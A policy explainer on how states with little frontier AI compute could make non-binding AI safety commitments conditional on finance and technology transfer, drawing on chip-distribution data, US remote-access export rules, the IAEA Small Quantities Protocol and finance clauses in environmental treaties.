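# Non-binding AI safety commitments conditional on finance and technology transfer

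## What does it mean to make an AI safety commitment conditional on finance and technology?

A government makes an AI safety commitment conditional on finance and technology when it promises a safety measure, such as inspecting data centres, but will carry it out only if other states supply money, equipment or expertise. Several environmental treaties contain such clauses. For AI, the exchange is still a proposal. It mostly concerns low-compute states, rich or poor, which host little frontier compute (the large clusters of specialised chips on which companies train and run the most capable AI models).

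An invented case shows the mechanics. Foreign companies want to build data centres in a low-compute state whose government employs nobody able to inspect one. The government signs a joint statement with a group of richer states. It promises to license every data centre above 50 megawatts and to file a report of serious AI incidents each quarter, even when there is nothing to list. The richer states promise $40 million over four years, training for 25 inspectors, and time on a computing cluster for the country's universities. The statement puts the steps in this order:

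1. The richer states pay the first $10 million and train the inspectors.
2. Once the money and the inspectors are in place, the government brings the licensing rule into force.
3. Once the rule is in force, the richer states open the computing account.
4. The government files its quarterly reports, and the richer states pay the later instalments and renew the account for as long as the reports arrive.

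A single text can contain both recipient-side and provider-side conditions. The licensing rule takes effect only after the money is provided, which is a recipient-side condition ("we act if you pay"). The computing account has a provider-side condition ("we pay if you act") because it is provided only once the rule is in place.

The direction of the condition matters most when neither side acts. If the statement contained only the recipient-side condition and the richer states never paid, the data centres would go up without licences and the government would still have kept its word. If it contained only the provider-side condition, the government would have to hire inspectors out of its own budget and hope for repayment. Careless drafting can also combine the two conditions into a deadlock, in which the government won't bring any of the rule into force until it receives the full sum, and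 the richer states won't pay any of the sum until the rule is in force. Instalments avoid this because one side goes first with an amount it can afford to lose.

### What "non-binding" changes

A statement of AI safety commitments might end with the sentence "This document is not legally binding." *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) defines a non-binding agreement as one that international law does not govern, so the legal rules on compliance and responsibility for breach do not apply. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on clarifying international law, is drafting its own account. *Non-legally binding international agreements* (Fife, 2026), which presents the draft for the Commission's drafting committee, describes them as written agreements between states or international organisations that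 do not in themselves create rights or obligations under international law. Ministries and agencies can also make them, so a national AI regulator might sign one without its foreign ministry.

According to the committee, an express sentence like the example above is "normally sufficient" to settle a text's status. It may not be sufficient if other provisions contradict it, and Fife mentions a dispute-settlement clause as one possible complication. Such a clause is likely in a conditional exchange, because each side will want someone to rule on whether the other has met its condition.

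In a treaty, a recipient-side condition works as a legal defence. If the state does not perform its duty because the money did not arrive, it has not breached the treaty. A political promise cannot be legally breached, so why would a government make one conditional on payment when it is free to abandon the promise at any time?

The condition has political effects even when the commitment is non-binding. It sets a price for the licensing rule, so a donor who finds that price too high can object before signing. It also settles who must act first, and it gives the government a public justification for doing nothing. A minister who promised licensing in return for money that never arrived can blame the donors, whereas she would have broken her word if she had promised it outright and failed to deliver. A government that never wanted to license anything can use the same justification after naming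 a price that nobody would pay, and it is hard for outsiders to tell such a government from one that made the offer sincerely.

Non-binding status leaves the recipient worse placed than the donors. Forteau (2024), in *First report on non-legally binding international agreements*, a study for the Commission, treats it as undisputed that a state that violates such an agreement incurs no legal responsibility. The other side therefore cannot take countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a breach. It can still resort to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts. The donors in the invented case would want little more than that, since they can close the computing account, which no law obliged them to open. If the second instalment fails to arrive, the recipient still has a licensing rule and inspectors to pay, but no legal claim to the money. Either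 side can also revoke the agreement at any time, and Forteau treats it as an open question whether the principle of good faith rules out an arbitrary exit.

A non-binding text can still be precise enough to specify "fifty megawatts" or "each quarter." Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, separate an agreement's precision from how strongly it obliges and how much it delegates to a third party, though people often conflate the three. Precision may even matter more than legal form. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* describes empirical comparisons of compliance with binding and non-binding duties as equivocal, and treats precise duties and effective non-compliance procedures as essential. It also says that binding treaties have a better reputation for effectiveness where political will was strong, as with the ozone agreements and arms control.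 That reputation is weaker evidence for the binding form than it seems, because governments that already intend to act are also the most willing to bind themselves.

### Why governments choose the form, and what they give up

Governments mostly choose non-binding commitments because they are quick. In the United States a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and presidents have largely stopped seeking it. Bradley and colleagues report that the Clinton administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and the Obama administration about five, while the Biden administration had sent three in total by the end of 2022. When a House committee asked Secretary of State John Kerry in 2015 why the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty, he answered that passing one had "become physically impossible". Climate negotiators faced the same obstacle. Duck of Minerva's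 *Domestic Politics, Climate Change, and International Ambition* (2015) defends the American insistence on non-binding pledges before the Paris conference on the grounds that the Senate was unlikely to ratify anything stronger. An AI exchange in which the United States is a main supplier would also face this obstacle.

Fast-changing technology is another reason to keep the commitments non-binding. Hathaway suggests in *Nonbinding International Agreements* that non-binding texts may be better suited to fields where technology changes quickly. A discussion at the Carnegie Endowment (1999) had already attributed the use of such texts in arms control and environmental policy to their speed and flexibility. A 50-megawatt threshold could be outdated within two years. Officials can revise a joint statement at their next meeting, while a treaty amendment may need a new round of ratifications.

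Hathaway also notes that negotiators sometimes prefer a non-binding text because they can keep it secret. That motive fits poorly with a conditional promise, since a secret condition cannot serve as a public justification. American practice has become somewhat more open since September 2023, when the executive branch became required to report certain non-binding agreements to Congress and publish them. The requirement chiefly covers agreements likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, and those made by the Defense Department and the intelligence community are exempt.

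Both sides are free to leave a non-binding commitment, but both lose something by not having a binding one. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* explains what a binding text adds. Other states judge non-compliance more harshly, so it does more damage to a government's reputation. Legal duties also become part of bureaucratic routine and strengthen domestic advocates, and courts can at least in principle apply them. A regulator in a low-compute state could cite a treaty duty in its yearly argument with the finance ministry, where a joint statement would be much weaker support.

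Reputation and reciprocity still help enforce non-binding commitments. Bradley and colleagues point out that international law itself relies heavily on such informal enforcement, which is why non-binding agreements often work much as binding ones do. Hathaway's slides contain a rule of thumb for when this is enough. A state that has to commit a great deal up front may want a binding agreement, to make its partner more likely to perform. Where both sides perform repeatedly, each round of performance is the incentive for the next. By that test, the quarterly reports and the renewable computing account probably do not need legal force, but a donor asked to build a whole data centre before the first report arrives would be right to hesitate.

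### Who owes what

The $40 million figure raises the question of *burden-sharing*, which is how states divide the cost of reaching a goal they all want. Governments could divide it by income, responsibility for the problem, expected benefit, or how much each is willing to pay.

Environmental diplomacy usually divides obligations by the principle of *common but differentiated responsibilities*. All states share the duty, but how much each owes depends on how much it contributed to the problem and what it can afford. These two criteria lead to different conclusions about the same state more often for AI than for climate. For example, a rich state with no large computing clusters has contributed little to the risks of the most capable models, but it can pay for its own inspectors. A poor state with little compute can claim help on both counts.

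*Technology transfer* is the supply of equipment, knowledge, skills or access that lets the recipient use a technology. Training 25 inspectors therefore counts as a transfer even though no hardware crosses a border, while delivering chips to a recipient with no electricity supply and no engineers does not.

Hosting chips is also different from hosting the companies that build models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, uses the term "frontier AI states" for countries whose companies develop the most advanced general-purpose models. In January 2025 the report counted mainly the United States and China, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. A state could host many of other countries' data centres without being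 a frontier AI state, in which case it would have many data centres to license but very little say over the models.

### What states can share, and why they would

Dennis and colleagues define AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader social benefits. They sort the things on offer into three groups:

- Development resources: computing power, data, skilled people, and information about how developers train models.
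- Access to finished systems: applications, openly released models, or an interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model running elsewhere.
- Financial proceeds: a part of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from them, which could reach recipients as cash, as shares in companies or through a global fund.

In the invented exchange, the cluster time and the inspectors' training are development resources. The $40 million is harder to classify because, if it comes from an ordinary aid budget, it is finance but not a share of the money earned from AI.

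Each group has its own weakness. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that sharing resources helps countries build their own capabilities but may spread powerful technology with harmful uses. Access to systems looks easier to arrange but needs safeguards against misuse. Money leaves recipients the most freedom, but it is hard to organise and may not help a country that wants to take part in developing AI. The groups also differ as bargaining tools, because a provider-side condition has force only while the provider still has something to withhold. A provider can shut off an interface or a computing account as soon as a report is late, but it cannot take back a model already downloaded or training an inspector has already received.

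Whether a safety condition is attached to sharing AI's benefits depends on the motive for sharing them. Dennis and colleagues identify three motives: inclusive economic growth and development; technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control; and the strategic interests of the leading states, including the international cooperation they want. They describe access to benefits as conditional on safety only under the strategic motive.

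A donor who wants better diagnosis in rural clinics would defeat their own purpose by withdrawing the software over a late incident report. Someone who cares about self-determination also has reasons to dislike conditions. Dennis and colleagues warn that heavy conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models or a duty to use only the provider's cloud, could undermine a recipient's ability to build anything of its own. A sudden withdrawal could also leave a recipient that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than it was before the offer.

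A donor can have a strategic interest in offering benefits in exchange for safety commitments, because AI incidents can cross borders. Each state may be tempted to ignore common standards, or to stay out of an agreement if it fears for its domestic AI industry. Benefits tied to participation give states a reason to join and comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists such benefits as an inducement for states that are not at the forefront of AI, while acknowledging that there are other reasons to share them. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers, from the American perspective, how money or monitored access to private cutting-edge models could make international agreements possible.

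Even strategic donors have goals other than safety, though. Dennis and colleagues list larger market shares, help with export controls and diplomatic support against rivals under the same motive. A government with limited computing time to give away may well value a vote or a customs inspection more than a quarterly incident report.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) compares benefit-sharing to foreign aid as a form of soft-power rivalry between the United States and China, and argues that "sharing" may mirror dependency. It says recipient governments want development and control over their own AI economies. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed balancing access against safety in a single scheme. Any such scheme needs the agreement of recipient governments, which may ask whose strategy a condition such as incident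 reporting serves.

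## What could states with little frontier compute promise that would make AI safer?

A safety promise is worth paying for only if keeping it lowers some risk. A promise from a state that hosts few advanced chips may not do so, because most of the world's frontier compute is in a single country.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, published the most recent count in October 2026, using customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The American share is still rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays the same data, reports that the United States received 60% to 63%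 of each year's new compute between 2022 and 2024, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI similarly found that in May 2025 the United States accounted for about three-quarters of the performance of the world's working GPU clusters, and China for 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in high-performance computing, played marginal roles.

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the places where customers can rent AI chips from public clouds, instead of measuring computing power. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found such chips in 33 countries, 24 with chips suitable for training models and nine with only chips for running finished ones. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives 32 countries for the same research, and more than 150 with virtually nothing. Brazil is the only host in South America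 and South Africa the only one in Africa. The United States had 26 of the 132 cloud hubs, a far smaller share than in Epoch AI's figures, because each hub counts once whatever its size. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, calls the countries with training chips the Compute North, those that can only run models the Compute South, and the rest the Compute Desert.

Low-compute states differ widely in what they could promise. Many are poor. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, observes that most developing countries have no dedicated AI regulator and many lack even basic data-protection rules, so they would have to build any capacity for inspections from scratch. India, Brazil and Indonesia are large and have AI ambitions of their own. India already runs a public computing programme, the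 IndiaAI Mission, and agreeing to cap its growth would be a much bigger concession than agreeing to file reports. The Gulf monarchies are rich and are building capacity quickly. In June 2026, Carnegie Endowment researchers described them as offering energy and capital to attract developers.

Malaysia, a middle-income country that has become a host for foreign companies' computing, fits none of these descriptions. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates activities on a country's territory from those of firms headquartered there. For example, it records four positions in the AI supply chain on Vietnam's territory and one held by Vietnamese firms. Neither hosting an activity nor being home to the firm behind it gives a government control by itself. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at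 the end of 2025.

### The objection: the other states hardly matter

If a few states host nearly all training, promises from the others change little. Suppose Bolivia promised, in return for money from richer states, to license every frontier training run in its territory. No developer trains frontier models there, so none would apply for a license, and the richer states would have paid for a rule that applied to no one.

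*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, acknowledges that the gap between countries that develop frontier AI and those that mostly use it has narrowed safety cooperation to a few decision-makers. It also discusses what economists call a privileged group, meaning actors with enough resources and motive to supply a public good whatever anyone else does. If the United States and China were such a group for AI safety, they could reach an agreement and everyone else would benefit without signing anything. Paying other states to join would then be a kindness or a diplomatic favour, and the safety argument for it would be weak.

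The objection is correct about frontier training in most of the world today, but it would be wrong to treat a country's share of compute as a measure of its share of the risk. Customers can use chips that are thousands of kilometres away, and anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model for free.

### Chips in one country, harm in another

*Remote access* means using the chips in someone else's data centre over the internet, usually by renting them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warns that, because of remote access, a cluster's location does not necessarily determine who uses it. China is the clearest case, as some Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad because the United States restricts the sale of those chips to them.

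The ChinaTalk newsletter article *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share was about a third, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with links to Chinese tenants.

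These estimates are rough. In April the same newsletter had put remote access at more than a third of Chinese compute, and it calls its new numbers illustrative. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar estimate. It expected remote access to provide 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026, with about three-quarters of that remote capacity in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. A country with a tiny share of the world's compute can therefore matter a great deal to a particular developer.

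ChinaTalk's concern is the American lead over China, which is different from safety. People disagree about whether slowing Chinese companies makes AI safer, and a longer lead might only give American companies more time to build dangerous systems. Remote access matters for safety because a developer of any nationality could escape supervision at home by renting chips in a country where data centres don't check who their customers are. The host government is well placed to require these checks.

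Open-weight models also weaken the link between chips and harm. The developer may train the model in California or Hangzhou, but a criminal can run a copy in a country with no large data centre, and nobody can withdraw it. Small models have also become more capable. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Such benchmarks may be a poor measure of dangerous skills, but the result suggests that a user can get strong performance from modest hardware. Large-scale misuse still needs many chips because serving a model to many users takes a lot of compute, a point ChinaTalk makes about stolen models.

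Remote access to data centres makes promises from host states such as Malaysia more valuable. Open-weight models reduce the value of promises about data centres everywhere, and make ordinary state functions such as policing and protecting hospitals more important. Every government has to perform these functions, even if it hosts no advanced chips.

### Eight duties a low-compute state could take on

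The costs in this table are those that fall on the state making the promise, before any donor helps.

| Duty | Risk it reduces | Main cost | Can outsiders check it? | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control the re-export of chips | Developers get chips that the supplying country has forbidden them | Customs staff, lost trade | Partly, by comparing trade records | Now, in transit countries |
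| License and inspect new data centres | Large training runs that no regulator knows about | Trained inspectors, slower investment | Partly: the building is visible from space, the work inside is not | Now in host countries, later elsewhere |
| Refuse projects banned elsewhere | Developers move to the most lenient country | Lost investment and rent | Poorly, unless the operator identifies its customers | Mostly later |
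| Report incidents | Other states repeat an avoidable failure | A small office, some embarrassment | Partly, against press reports | Now |
| Criminalise misuse | Offenders use AI for cyber or biological attacks from a country that cannot prosecute them | Drafting, police and court training | The law is easy to read, enforcement hard to measure | Now |
| Secure critical systems | AI-assisted attacks on power, banks and hospitals | High, and it recurs every year | Only with the state's consent | Now |
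| Test models in local languages | Safeguards fail outside the main training languages | Linguists, access to models | Yes, others can repeat the tests | Now |
| Support common standards | Gaps and conflicts between national rules | Officials' time and travel | Yes, by comparing the rules | Now, and more if compute spreads |

The evidence is best for re-export controls, because a shipment usually leaves a record in two countries. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two sets of records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove what any particular shipment contained. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million)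 into China through all routes by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. A country that promised to control re-exports could be judged partly by whether the gap between its export records and its trading partners' import records closed.

Governments already bargain over this duty. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, went further and began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement. This works much like a provider-side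 condition, since a country that controls its chips better has a stronger case for receiving more. Washington may also impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The same American rule shows what licensing a data centre could involve. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies with a parent in China or certain other restricted countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the data centre won't say, the exporter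 must treat that as a warning sign.

A low-compute state could ask the same questions about every large customer, whatever its nationality, and share the answers with the other parties. It would have to choose its threshold carefully. With servers and cooling, 750 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, so the hypothetical government that licenses only data centres above 50 megawatts would miss sites dozens of times larger than the American limit. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to declare their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

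Outsiders can check only part of such a promise. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. An unlicensed data center the size of several warehouses would be hard to hide, but satellite images don't show who is renting it or whether it is training a model or running a video service. Tenants can also rent through intermediaries. ChinaTalk gives the example of Megaspeed, a company under US criminal investigation that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and once planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia.

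Refusing projects that other countries ban is the weakest of the eight duties today. Governments have banned few kinds of AI development outright, so developers have little reason to move a project abroad to avoid a ban. If a group of leading states did limit dangerous training runs, the duty would quickly become important. One country's refusal would not be enough, because a company with sites in three countries can move its work if only one of them objects. ByteDance and Alibaba, for example, applied to put 1.12 million chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk. American officials returned the applications without acting on them.

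A refusal also needs a definition that operators cannot interpret loosely. The US rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in shops and video feeds. The operator of the two largest Johor sites earns 69% of its revenue from one company, which ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If officials apply the exemption broadly, much of the computing they meant to control could be classed as recommendation. Inspectors in a low-compute state would face the same problem with less expertise.

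Incident reporting costs little and is useful wherever the chips are. A hospital in Nairobi can discover a dangerous fault in a model that an American company trained. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that outsiders can use to partly check official reports. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), an entry in the monitor, describes engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and rented servers there. The monitor appears to draw on press articles, so it will catch the fewest incidents in countries with few journalists, where it is also hardest to tell whether an empty official report is accurate.

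Criminal laws and better security matter now because open-weight models are already available everywhere. A law against AI-assisted cyberattacks lets a government prosecute an offender whose victims live abroad, if its police can find him. Security is the more expensive of the two. Stauffacher describes how military strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the fighting. The strikes show how much damage a country can suffer when its essential services rely on computers it neither owns nor hosts. An AI-assisted cyberattack could exploit the same dependence, although the strikes are not themselves evidence about AI misuse.

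States with little compute have their clearest advantage in testing models in local languages. Stauffacher notes that developers train models overwhelmingly on English, Chinese and a few other languages, and that quality is worse in the thousands of languages that the training data barely represents. Safeguards may also be weaker in those languages. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison in English might answer the same question in Hausa. The developer may employ nobody who could notice, but a university in northern Nigeria could test for this in an afternoon if it had access to the model. Other testers can repeat the work, so a donor can have the results checked.

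Common standards make the other duties more useful, since incident reports from forty countries are hard to compare if each uses its own form. Stauffacher proposes voluntary cooperation on reporting formats, evaluation methods and model documentation. He argues that states and developers have a practical reason to join because incompatible rules are expensive. He cites a 2024 United Nations count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that were outside all the major international initiatives on AI governance. Signing up to a standard does little for safety if the government has nobody to apply it.

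The objection is therefore strongest against paying for data-centre inspectors in countries without data centres, and weak against paying for customs controls in Malaysia or language tests in Nigeria. Donors should decide what to fund country by country and be able to change it, because a country's position can change quickly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world outside the United States, China and Europe will have only about 11% of compute in 2031. But Stanford HAI reports that the global total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so even a small share can soon amount to very large clusters.

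### Duties that grow with capacity

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, faced a similar range of countries in the 1970s. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, under which each state accounts for its nuclear material and the Agency sends inspectors to verify the accounts. Many members had no reactor and hardly any material, so full inspections there would have cost money and found nothing.

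The Agency offered these states a Small Quantities Protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of its detailed procedures. A state qualified if it had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor and stayed below fixed limits, including one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium (with a formula that adjusts for enrichment), ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty tonnes of thorium. The state still promised not to divert material to weapons and had to keep national accounts of its nuclear material. If it exceeded a limit or brought material into a facility, the suspended procedures came back into force without a new negotiation.

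The original protocol had a serious flaw because it suspended the procedures the Agency needed to check whether a state qualified. The state did not have to submit an initial inventory, and the Agency lost its normal right to inspect, so the Agency largely had to take the state's word. The state also did not have to announce a new reactor until six months before nuclear material arrived, when the building could be almost complete.

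In 2005 the Agency's staff told its Board of Governors that the protocol was a weak point in the safeguards system. The issue was urgent because Saudi Arabia, a rich state with plans of its own, was obtaining a protocol on the old terms. That September the Board revised the standard text to exclude any state with an existing or planned nuclear facility. States that still qualified had to submit an initial inventory and notify the Agency as soon as they decided to build a facility, and the Agency regained its right to inspect.

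In a version for AI, every participating state could promise to submit a short yearly declaration of its large data centres, even if it has none, and to name an official to receive incident reports. Licensing, customer checks and regular inspections would begin only when the state passed an agreed amount of compute. Following the 2005 revision, the state should also accept an occasional visit while it is still below the threshold, and report a large data centre when it approves the project. Early notice matters even more for AI than for reactors, because companies can turn empty land into a working data centre in under two years, according to Epoch AI.

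The comparison is limited because the same number of chips can train a better model each year as methods improve, while a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1971. Stauffacher accepts that fixed compute numbers will become a weaker guide and wants a scientific panel to review them regularly. His own threshold applies to AI systems, not countries. Binding duties would begin when a system had used 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations in training and had been shown to be exceptionally capable. He takes the idea from bank regulation after 2008, when regulators agreed on common rules for banks whose failure would endanger the world economy and left the others to national law.

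Chips are also easier to divide than a reactor. A company could spread a training run over several sites, each below the threshold, which is why the US rule counts linked data centres together. A country could also truthfully declare that it has no large data centres while its companies rent thousands of chips abroad, so the declaration would have to cover large rentals.

The 2005 revision changed an existing protocol only if the state agreed to the new text, and some states kept the old one for many years. Saudi Arabia asked to give up its protocol only in 2024, by which time it had built most of a small research reactor. A non-binding AI statement would be easier to rewrite, but a government that preferred the lighter duties could still refuse the new version. If the first version had an expiry date, that government would have to accept the revised thresholds or lose the support that came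 with them.

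## How do treaties make duties depend on finance and technology?

A state that took on duties like these would want them reduced or postponed if the promised support never came. Negotiators have put recipient-side conditions ("we act if you pay") into several environmental treaties since 1990. Some of that wording could go into an AI declaration almost unchanged, but its legal effect would not carry over to a non-binding text.

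The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators. The United Nations climate convention and the Biodiversity Convention both date from 1992. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. The clauses that make duties depend on finance and technology are very similar across the four treaties, except on who decides whether the support was enough.

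| Clause | Operative words | Duties that depend on support | Who judges whether support was adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, Article 5(5) to 5(7) | Implementation "will depend upon" financial cooperation and technology transfer | Limits on producing and consuming listed chemicals | The Meeting of the Parties |
| Climate convention, Article 4.7 | "The extent to which" developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" the donors | All the developing countries' commitments | The article names nobody |
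| Biodiversity Convention, Article 20(4) | Almost the same | All the developing countries' commitments | The article names nobody |
| Stockholm Convention, Article 13(4) | Almost the same, with "technical assistance" added | All the developing countries' commitments | The article names nobody |
| Paris Agreement, Articles 3, 4.5 and 9 | Donors "shall provide" finance, and more support "will allow for higher ambition" | None expressly | Does not arise |

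### The Montreal procedure

The original Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to make their cuts. *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval, 1999), a student note in a law journal, recounts that the treaty mentioned financial help only in general terms and set up no way to deliver it. Malaysia called the treaty inequitable, and India and China had strong reservations. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out the main chemicals completely, created a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and wrote the condition on finance and technology into Article 5.

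UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990), the text that the United Nations Environment Programme publishes, sets out what a developing country can do if the support falls short:

1. The country takes "all practicable steps", still cannot keep to one of its limits because money or technology was inadequate, and notifies the Protocol's secretariat in writing.
2. The secretariat immediately sends a copy to all the parties.
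3. Until the parties next meet, nobody may invoke the non-compliance procedure against the country.
4. The Meeting of the Parties considers the case, taking into account that the country's duties depend on support, and decides on "appropriate action".
5. The Meeting can also decide to keep the non-compliance procedure on hold for longer.

The country's limits stay in force throughout, and only the procedure for dealing with a failure to meet them stops. The Protocol does not list the appropriate actions, so the Meeting could look for more money, discuss a later deadline, or conclude that the support had been adequate.

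The parties try to decide by consensus. If they can't, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties, so neither group can reject a complaint or grant an exemption alone. Deadlock favours the donors, though, because on the plainest reading a developing country's protection from the non-compliance procedure ends with the Meeting unless the Meeting extends it. Duval describes this protection more broadly than Article 5(7) does, as if the procedure never applied to a developing country whose failure results from inadequate support.

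The requirement to take all practicable steps could also cause trouble for a country that sends a formal notification. Duval reports that in 1996 the Chinese government estimated the cost of removing CFCs from refrigerator production at $260 million, and warned that it could not meet its commitments without more funding and technology. At the same time, state planners were aiming for a 30% increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. If China had sent a notification, other parties could reasonably have asked how that target was consistent with taking all practicable steps.

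### Conditions with no one to apply them

Article 4.7 of the climate convention has no such procedure. A developing country that fails to submit its emissions inventory and blames late funding can cite the article, but it has no notice to file, no meeting has to consider its case, and nothing protects it in the meantime. A donor that thinks the funding was adequate has no formal way to dispute the claim either.

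The Convention on Biological Diversity uses nearly the same sentence. Its Article 20 (Financial Resources) adds that implementation will take into account that development and the eradication of poverty are developing countries' "first and overriding priorities", and the climate convention has a similar passage. A recipient can therefore argue that it had more urgent uses for its own money and officials, even when the support arrived in full.

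The Stockholm negotiators narrowed that second argument. In the text on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties, poverty and development still come first, but the parties must give "due consideration" to protecting human health and the environment. The Stockholm Convention also requires its conference of the parties to review the level of funding regularly, but the review covers the funding mechanism as a whole, so it does not settle whether a particular shortfall excuses a particular country. Two parties that disagree about this could go to a conciliation commission, which can only make recommendations.

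For a long time, the Stockholm Convention had no compliance procedure against which a party might need to invoke the condition, so it hardly mattered that nobody could rule on it. The parties were supposed to agree on a procedure as soon as practicable after the convention entered into force in 2004. They did so only in May 2023, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023).

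The Paris Agreement of 2015 ties duties to support even more loosely. Before the conference, small island states, the least developed countries and the African group wanted binding finance commitments from developed countries, most of which wanted no substantive finance obligations, according to Wewerinke-Singh and Doebbler (2016), in *The Paris Agreement*. The Agreement falls between these positions. It requires developed countries to provide finance and recognises that developing countries need support and could aim higher with more of it, but no article makes developing countries' duties depend on that support. Because each government writes its own climate pledge, many developing countries have put such a condition in their pledges instead.

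An earlier text, the Bali Action Plan of 2007, came closer to making action conditional on support. Under it, developing countries were to negotiate actions "supported and enabled by technology, financing and capacity-building". Such wording ties the support to the action itself, so an unfunded action arguably falls outside the promise.

### Condition, prediction or political statement?

Lawyers can read "will depend on" in three ways, and the choice decides whether a country that received too little has broken the treaty.

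The reading most favourable to recipients is that Article 4.7 sets a true condition, so developing countries owe effective action only if donors provide effective support. Haidy Ahmed argues for this reading in Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Pays?* (2026). She represented Egypt in the International Court of Justice's recent advisory proceedings on climate change, so she is not a neutral observer, but her argument has a basis in the structure of the convention. Developing countries accepted general duties "in return for assistance", as GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, part of a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, puts it. If they took on those duties in exchange for assistance, it would be odd to enforce them against a country that never received it.

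Alternatively, Article 4.7 may only be a prediction that poor countries will fail without help. Its wording gives this reading some support, because it uses "will" where the climate convention's finance provisions use "shall". The Court relied on the word "shall" when it held that developed countries have a binding duty to provide finance under the Paris Agreement. A separate opinion by Judge Xue also fits this reading. She wrote that developing countries without support would be unable to reconcile adapting to climate change with fighting poverty, but this concerns their ability to act and doesn't settle what their duties are.

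The two readings produce different results for a country that receives nothing but could easily pay for itself. A true condition would release the country from its duty, whereas if the clause is a prediction, it was wrong about this country and the duty remains. The Montreal procedure is closer to the prediction, because a country must have tried to comply and been unable to. For AI, the difference matters most for rich states with little compute, such as the Gulf monarchies. A clause modelled on Article 4.7 could excuse them if donors failed to pay, but one modelled on the Montreal procedure probably would not.

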